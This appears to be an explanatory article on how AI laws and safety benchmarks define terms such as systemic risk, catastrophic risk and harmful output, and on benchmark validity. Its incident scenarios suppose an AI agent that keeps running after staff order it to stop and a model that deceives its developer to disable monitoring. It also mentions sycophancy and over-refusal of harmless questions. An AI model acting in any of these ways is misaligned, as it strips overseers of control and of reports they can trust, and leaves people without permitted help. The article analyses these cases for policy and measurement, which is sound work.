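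Recital 7 is unusually direct evidence that an unclear term led to a change in the law. But legislators also objected that the old definition could make more systems high-risk than they thought justified. They could have made the term equally clear by including everything inside a lift, so the amendment was partly a decision about how much to regulate.

The new wording also fits poorly with the draft European standard on AI risk management. Under that wording, a system that protects an empty archive from fire could be a safety component, but the draft standard doesn't count property damage on its own as harm.

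### Leaving a word open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. This wording is defensible because a level that suits a program for sorting job applications would be far too low for a surgical robot. Legislators expected standards bodies to supply the detail.

This works only if the standards arrive on time. Legislators write in recital 2 of the Omnibus that late standards and delays in setting up national supervision made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. According to the European Parliament, they postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and those for AI built into products to August 2, 2028. The open wording left companies with little guidance while they waited, though it did not cause the delays.

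Even so, legislators used open wording again in the same amendment when they banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems that foreseeably produce such images if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Under Recital 12, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. As filters improve, providers will have to do more, even if the law stays the same.

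The recital is more precise about "realistic", which applies to the person's face, voice or body, however absurd the setting. A lifelike nude of a real person on the Moon would fall under the ban, but a cartoon would not.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report* separates systemic risks from malicious use, so the risk that a model helps someone make nerve gas is a malicious-use risk in the report but a systemic risk under the Act.

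Nobody can determine a model's systemic risk from its specifications, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

California's law on the most advanced models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 and includes any later fine-tuning in the total. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

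6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The model is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Its developer can work this out before training begins, which would be impossible with a test for "significant impact".

Compute is still an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids SB 53, although its model may be no safer than one trained with slightly more. The California legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

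SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check them. It can recommend changes but not make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "foundation model", but legislators dropped that power, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself.

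### How three documents define the gravest harms

California's SB 53 specifies how many deaths or serious injuries count as a catastrophe under that law. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, originally used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts that the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text, then negotiated a compromise that used much of that text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended Act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Summaries from 2025 may therefore give the wrong term and threshold.

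The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the code.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Minimum size | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | None |
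| Kinds of event | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Same | At least: the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
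| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The definitions of catastrophic risk don't directly determine what a developer has to report. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that injures even one person. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer, that counts even when no one is injured, as long as the deception undermines monitoring outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

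### One incident under the three documents

Suppose that in March 2027 a hospital group with sites in Los Angeles, New York and Lyon uses a Californian company's largest model as an agent to manage its medicine refrigerators. The company is above every threshold and has signed the EU code. The agent misreads a temperature log and sends out spoiled doses. One patient dies and 30 become seriously ill.

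| Version of events | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | No report | No report | Report within 10 days |
| The same mistake kills 60 people | No report | No report | Report within 10 days |
| Staff order the agent to stop, it carries on, and one patient dies | Report within 15 days, if this is "loss of control" | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | Report within 10 days |
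| A thief copies the model's weights and nobody suffers any injury | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| The model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, materially increasing catastrophic risk, and nobody suffers any injury | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report only if this is also a serious security breach or another listed harm |

The results for New York assume that its definition of a critical safety incident also matches California's. The company would send its reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and the EU's AI Office. None of the three documents requires the hospital group to report, although its staff could use the channels that the two states provide for the public.

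The mistake that kills 60 people is well above California's numerical threshold, but the kind of event excludes it from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The model did not help with a weapon, escape control, or do anything that would be one of the listed crimes if a person had done it. Manslaughter is not on the list.

In the version where the agent ignores an order to stop, the reporting duty depends on "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. The company could argue that its engineers could have shut the agent down at any time, while a regulator could reply that the hospital had already lost control of it. The company judges its own model first, so if it reads the term narrowly, it could leave the incident unreported. The European documents avoid this question by defining incidents by the harm they cause, but they would not clearly cover a model that deceives its developer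 without hurting anyone.

### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. The institute's chair said its focus had been on security from the start. He may have been right about most of its research, but in 2023 the government also listed bias among the harms to assess.

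The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its published tasks also included assessing the AI systems of foreign rivals and protecting American companies from foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

| Date | Old name | New name | Documented change in remit |
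|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Criminal misuse added; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Foreign rivals' systems and foreign regulation added to its published tasks |
| September 2026 | Artificial intelligence, in US federal usage | Super Intelligence | None in the order's definition |

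Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names but kept testing whether models could help people make biological weapons, which many researchers would call safety work. The published tasks are better evidence of what the institutes were meant to do than the new names, which reflect the priorities each government wanted to advertise.

### "Super Intelligence" as a label for all AI

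*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of September 29, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for artificial intelligence in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) calls this the government's "preferred term". Librarians also use preferred terms, but they keep the old term as a cross-reference. According to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), the order forbids agencies to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

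The executive order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence, so the concept is unchanged. That law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A program that recommends films can therefore count as Super Intelligence. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone amends them.

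However, "superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning. It usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Under the order's definition, "Congress should ban superintelligence" would also mean banning programs that recommend films. The order writes the term as two capitalised words, which helps distinguish it from the older meaning only in writing.

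California's governor responded by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence. Giella reports that federal agencies have mostly complied, but some mix the terms. A State Department page describes an initiative as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. This does not necessarily violate the federal order, which sets no deadline for changing existing pages. Still, a search for only one of the terms could miss relevant documents.

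The new name could still lead to a change in the law if Congress passed a definition with a different scope. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence. The draft was due on November 28, and Wiley notes that it may include changes to the statutory definition of AI.

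### Open wording and legal certainty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates is unclear. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". He argued that legislators can't foresee every case, and that they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. More careful drafting can change which cases are unclear, but it can't eliminate them all.

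The case for open wording is stronger for AI because the technology changes faster than most statutes. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Open wording lets regulators deal with new systems without waiting for an amendment. Legislators also have good reason to leave detail to engineers, who are more likely to know what level of robustness is achievable.

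One argument against open wording is that a company needs to know its legal duties before it builds a product. A breach of the high-risk rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials in different member states may also read "appropriate" differently, and the Omnibus's recital 4 warns against such inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. A large company can hire lawyers to estimate what a regulator will accept, while a small one may have to guess or leave the market.

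Much of this conflict disappears if legislators use different methods for different questions. A numerical threshold is a good way to decide which developers a law covers, because developers can check it in advance and misclassifying one near the threshold does limited damage. Safety requirements for those developers are better left partly open, with guidance that officials can update. Reporting duties need more precision than SB 53 gives them, since a company may have only days to decide whether an event qualifies, and people outside the company may not know that it happened.

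### Vagueness challenges in court

In the United States, a court can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Borderline cases alone don't make a law void, since almost every law has some. Courts are usually more lenient with business regulation than with criminal law, partly because companies can take legal advice before they act.

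The AI company xAI used this argument in December 2025 against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also claimed that the law violated its right to free speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The decision was preliminary and did not settle whether the law's wording is too vague.

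Opponents of California's law on deceptive election deepfakes had more success. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025, but on free speech grounds, so the decision gives little guidance on how vague an AI law can be. Neither law depended on the meaning of "safety", "alignment", "robustness" or "trustworthiness".

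## What safety benchmarks say they measure

Safety benchmarks have to score every answer, so someone must decide which answers count as unsafe before the first run. Developers can't postpone that decision the way a legislator can leave a word such as "appropriate" for a court to settle later. Some developers write the decision down as a definition, while others leave it to whoever drafts the scoring instructions.

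### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the path from a word to a score in four levels, which they adapt from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology, and Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem. Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

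| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Any demeaning text about any group, on anyone's definition |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that links the word to things people can observe | The number of times a response compares women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts |
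| Measurements | The numbers | Seven such comparisons in 100 responses |

A systematised concept resembles a scope note, which indexers might use to exclude mild teasing from "demeaning text", but testers also have to specify what demeaning text looks like on the page and how to combine the separate signs into a score.

Separating the definition from the procedure lets more people take part in the argument. A disabled reader who knows nothing about the software can object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but only someone who reads the code will notice a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total.

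Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a tool for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms and rely on crowdworkers to decide what counts as one. Workers may disagree about whether a statistically true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, in which case the score mixes two concepts in unknown proportions.

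A benchmark that doesn't define what it measures still depends on decisions about what counts. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, for example, someone has to decide whether a match requires 30 consecutive tokens or 50, and whether a translation counts. If a programmer makes these choices while writing the test, a copyright dispute could later depend on a number that nobody discussed. Without a definition, it is also hard to tell whether two tests disagree because they measure different things or because one of them measures the same thing badly.

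### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Nobody can check a harm score against the true amount of harm, as a shopkeeper checks a scale against a known weight, so testers have to collect indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds, which also apply to an ordinary driving test:

| Kind of validity | Question | Driving test | Test for harmful output |
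|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | The candidate drives a car | A colleague finds the prompts and scoring rule sensible |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It includes junctions but not engine repair | The prompts cover every harm in the definition |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Experienced instructors give similar grades | Expert reviewers reach similar verdicts |
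| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | The result doesn't just reflect eyesight | The score doesn't just reflect rudeness |
| Predictive | Does it forecast related events outside the test? | People who pass have fewer crashes | Products with better scores lead to fewer complaints |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Experienced drivers beat beginners | A model scores worse after someone removes its refusals |
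| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Instructors teach only the test route | Developers make models refuse harmless questions |

A test can do well on some of these and badly on others. Its validity also depends on what it is used for, so evidence that a benchmark works for comparing research models doesn't show that it works for approving a hospital's chatbot.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom sets a stricter condition: a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The paper examines whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 prompts. If it could, one number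 for each model and the characteristics of each prompt should be enough to predict the results well.

A single number per AI system predicted HarmBench results less well than three numbers did. Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the results and scored the predictions by log-loss, a measure of error. The best statistical model with one number per system had a log-loss of 0.322, while one with separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258. Two AI systems can therefore earn the same HarmBench score in different ways, one by refusing to reproduce song lyrics and the other by refusing to help with crimes. The finding applies to this group of AI systems, and HarmBench could still measure several narrower attributes well.

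### Ten answers and two definitions

In an invented example, a developer wants to measure "harmful output" and considers two definitions. Under the first, an answer is harmful if it gives specific help to someone who wants to injure, defraud or spy on another person. Under the second, an answer is harmful if it presents cruelty or crime as acceptable, or demeans a person or group. A police force might reasonably prefer the definition based on help, and a school might prefer the one based on approval. A chatbot gives ten answers:

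| Answer | Harmful help? | Harmful approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock | No | No |
| 2. Describes in general terms how burglars choose houses | No | No |
| 3. Writes a fake email from a bank and warns that fraud is a crime | Yes | No |
| 4. Compares immigrants to insects in a joke | No | Yes |
| 5. Refuses to write a joke about disabled people | No | No |
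| 6. Tells an angry man that his brother deserves a beating | No | Yes |
| 7. Refuses to name an undetectable poison | No | No |
| 8. Agrees with a bully that a classmate is worthless | No | Yes |
| 9. Writes a crime story with no usable details | No | No |
| 10. Explains how to track a girlfriend's phone secretly and calls it sensible | Yes | Yes |
| Safety score (share of answers that are not harmful) | 80% | 60% |

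Suppose a rival chatbot gives harmful help in four of its ten answers and harmful approval in one. It scores 60% if "harmful output" means help and 90% if it means approval, so which chatbot ranks as safer also depends on the definition. Each developer could truthfully advertise its own chatbot's higher score for "harmful output".

The two columns differ because the term is ambiguous. Answer 2 shows that each definition can also be vague. If the chatbot mentions that burglars look for full letterboxes, one annotator may consider that specific help and another may not. Counting it as specific help would lower the first score to 70%.

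Experts don't always agree on such cases either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so his team held group discussions and several rounds of annotation. Another attributed low agreement partly to people's different views of safety. As with the training data that Kirk and colleagues studied, disagreement can be noise or a real difference in views, and users of a benchmark can't tell which from a single agreed label.

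The developer in the invented example could also record both properties and decide later how to combine them. Counting an answer as harmful if it has either property gives a score of 50%, while requiring both gives 90%. The industry consortium MLCommons separates recording from combining. Its earlier benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), specifies that the systems under test are general-purpose chatbots and defines 12 categories of hazard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies a newer standard to 11 of those categories and scores each response separately for "legitimization" and "enablement", which roughly match approval and help. One document contains the scoring rubric and another sets which scores count as a violation, so MLCommons can change the threshold without changing how annotators describe the answers.

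Real scores can differ even more than the invented ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open models and had the scorers from five benchmarks judge the same answers. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
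| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so the topics on their lists don't explain the gap. The scorers often disagreed about answers like number 2, such as explanations of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. But each scorer combines a rule with a particular AI model as judge, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not test the two separately, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much from errors by the judge models. ForbiddenQuestions, for example, uses a small, old judge model, which may account for part of its 97%.

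### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how often benchmark developers define what they test. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They found 2,189 that contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". They used GPT-4o mini to screen these down to 522, which 29 experts then read, keeping the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

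One expert coded each paper using a questionnaire about its phenomenon, task, scoring and claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first expert checked the categorization.

| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines its phenomenon | 78.2% (348) | All 445 |
| The paper gives no definition | 21.8% (97) | All 445 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% (about 166) | The 348 with definitions |
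| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | All 445 |
| The paper gives no such evidence | 46.6% | All 445 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | All 445 |

Adding the missing and contested definitions gives about 263 papers, or 59% of the total. "Contested" means that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one, so a benchmark can be in this group even if its developer chose a definition carefully. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example and find that alignment benchmarks often have contested definitions. Their recommendations describe the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but their results section describes it as a share of those with definitions. The counts in their appendix add up to 455, ten more than the number of papers, so the exact figure is uncertain.

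The reviewers' disagreements are a bigger reason for caution. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on whether a paper explicitly defined its phenomenon only 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. "Defined" evidently has borderline cases too. One reviewer might accept "harmlessness means avoiding harm" as a definition, while another might consider it a repetition of the word. The review is still good evidence that many definitions are weak, but not that the share is 22% rather than, say, 35%. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the figures also describe AI testing in general better than safety testing.

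Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. A developer testing for harmful output could apply them like this:

| Recommendation | Application |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what "harmful" includes and excludes, and score help and approval separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that models don't fail because of the required answer format |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample prompts from the whole range of harms, not just the easiest to find |
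| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Identify prompts from older tests and compare the results with the originals |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some prompts secret, since models may have seen published ones in training |
| Compare models statistically | Report the sample size and margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures to find out whether they have a cause unrelated to harm |
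| Justify construct validity | Explain why these prompts and this rule are evidence about harm outside the test |

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. A safety benchmark can have the same problem if it measures refusals well and its users report the result as "safety".

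### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined only safety benchmarks but defined safety broadly. They adopted Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety as the prevention of harm, and their search terms included fairness, bias and privacy. They coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which happened after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure.

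| Finding | Number of the 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bases its definitions or proxies on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Tests isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Relies mainly or only on binary results, such as pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

This way of sampling works better for finding the range of practices than for counting them, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The 38% doesn't mean that the other 62% lack a definition, because a developer can write a clear one without outside help. An outside framework doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the five scorers based on usage policies show.

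The figure for single-turn tests shows a more definite gap. In these tests, the model answers only one message. A real user can follow a refusal with a new excuse, or ask for a dangerous recipe one harmless-looking step at a time. If the developer's definition of harmful output covers replies anywhere in a conversation, a single-turn test has poor content validity, though it could still support a narrower claim about first replies.

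Yu and colleagues propose ten remedies. Three concern coverage. Developers should document what a test leaves out, search for unexpected failures, and test for known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Three concern risk. Developers should relate failure rates to how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. The last four concern measurement. Developers should define each harm and state whose values the definition reflects, record the exact version of everything in the test, use real conversations, and revise the test with the people it affects.

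To show how request frequency matters, they take refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and multiply the share of requests it doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Per 100,000 messages, this gives:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Expected requests | Expected requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
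| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

The paper's main text reports the highest result for violence, but according to its appendix and the arithmetic, the highest is for sexual content. The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected numbers differ by a factor of about 1,000. These numbers don't measure harm, because one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many answers about sex, and an answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless.

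Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, which adds severity and the number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A school choosing between the two products would want to compare the rates of inadequate responses, while a health authority deciding where to act first would want to compare the estimated harm. A definition of "more harmful" therefore needs to specify whether the harm is per conversation or across the whole population.

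### Measuring before the concept is settled

Developers can reply that scientists in other fields have measured things before defining them. In the eighteenth century, people used thermometers without a settled theory of temperature. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, recounts that even the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to make their readings more consistent.

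Scientists could not use theory to identify the best thermometer, because they needed a trustworthy thermometer to test the theory. In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when something irrelevant changed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove them right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang argues that scientists refined the concept of temperature and the instruments together, using each to correct the other.

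Some useful measures never acquire a deep theory. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) mentions checking whether a newborn is in good condition right after birth. Midwives score five signs, including breathing and heart rate, and add up the points. The total only needs to identify the babies who need help, not capture everything "good condition" means.

Rankings may also be more dependable than the scores behind them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that when researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, the accuracy figures changed but the models ranked in the same order. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human exams, reports this argument and adds that such rankings are stable only if all the models were trained on the same data. Companies train their chatbots on different data, so the argument gives little support to rankings of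 commercial products.

The comparison with temperature has limits too. Temperature turned out to be one quantity, but harm may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes concepts such as poverty as too varied for one scale and needing several measures, depending on people's goals and values. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. Stewart and colleagues' results suggest that even refusing harmful requests is not a single quantity. Another difference is that people act on the safety label before anyone has refined the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) notes that benchmark users sort models into "safe" and "unsafe" when they choose which to deploy. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test, whereas the weather does not change in response to being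 measured.

The reply may still hold despite these differences, but that depends on evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) proposes that researchers first state what they want to infer from a score, then list the conditions under which the inference would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports. The claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers needs much more support than the claim that it refused 380 of 400 particular requests, which requires little more than careful counting.

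A safety test could pass a version of Regnault's check if its scores barely changed when developers swapped in another competent judge model or reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Agreement between separately built tests of the same definition would also support the test. The most persuasive evidence would be that products with better scores went on to cause fewer injuries, frauds or complaints among comparable users. A benchmark could then be useful, as the newborn score is, even if philosophers still disagreed about harm.

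Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that link their scores to an established measure of real outcomes. They name MEDFAIR, which connects fairness scores to clinical performance, as an exception. Thermometers improved partly because people used them, compared them and reported problems. The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies relied on internal tests, simulated attacks, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a developer who doesn't hear from a benchmark's users has little chance of discovering that a definition needs changing.

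## Whether tests with the same label agree

Researchers can check a benchmark without hearing from its users by comparing its scores with those of other tests. The scores should agree with those from tests of the same property (the convergent check) and agree less with those from tests of other properties (the discriminant check). If two bathroom scales rank five people differently, at least one is measuring weight incorrectly. But a faulty scale that ranked people by height could still seem accurate, because tall people tend to be heavier, so its owner should also compare its rankings with tape measurements.

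These checks can catch two mistakes that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. Both occur with safety benchmarks.

### Comparing safety scores with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the discriminant check on dozens of language models to find out whether a developer could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. The title is their term for presenting such a general improvement as progress on safety.

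They first needed a single number for each model's general capability, which they calculated from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They found the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component.
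4. They used each model's weighted total as its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. With only two benchmarks whose scores rise together, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and half a standard deviation above average on the second would have a combined score of about 1.06.

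For 26 chat models, this one score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where they set higher scores to mean safer models. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

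The table applies the same cutoff to negative correlations:

| Label | Rises with capability | Weak link | Falls with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 | | |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS 0.82 | | MACHIAVELLI −0.50; sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ with clear context 0.77; Winogender 0.76 | CrowS-Pairs 0.29; Discrim-Eval 0.33; BBQ with ambiguous context −0.37 | |
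| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 | | |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA 0.78; QuALITY 0.89 | | |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy) | Brier score 0.96 | Root mean square error 0.20 | |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66; AdvGLUE++ 0.46 | Human-written jailbreaks −0.31; GCG −0.28 | TAP −0.43 |
| Weaponization risk | | | Biology −0.88; chemistry −0.81; cybersecurity −0.86 |

In 2024, more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, while the other two benchmarks in that row measure how a model behaves. Treating "machine ethics" as one property would be the jingle fallacy.

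The robustness row also mixes properties. AdvGLUE changes the wording of ordinary language questions, while GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request to get the model to comply. Scores on the unaltered AdvGLUE questions correlate with capability at 0.62, about as strongly as scores on the altered ones, so the alterations did little to make AdvGLUE measure something separate from capability.

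Even one label on one set of answers can cover two properties. A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose model A is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time, while model B is 95% sure and right 90% of the time:

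| Model | Calibration error, squared | Second term | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.0925 |

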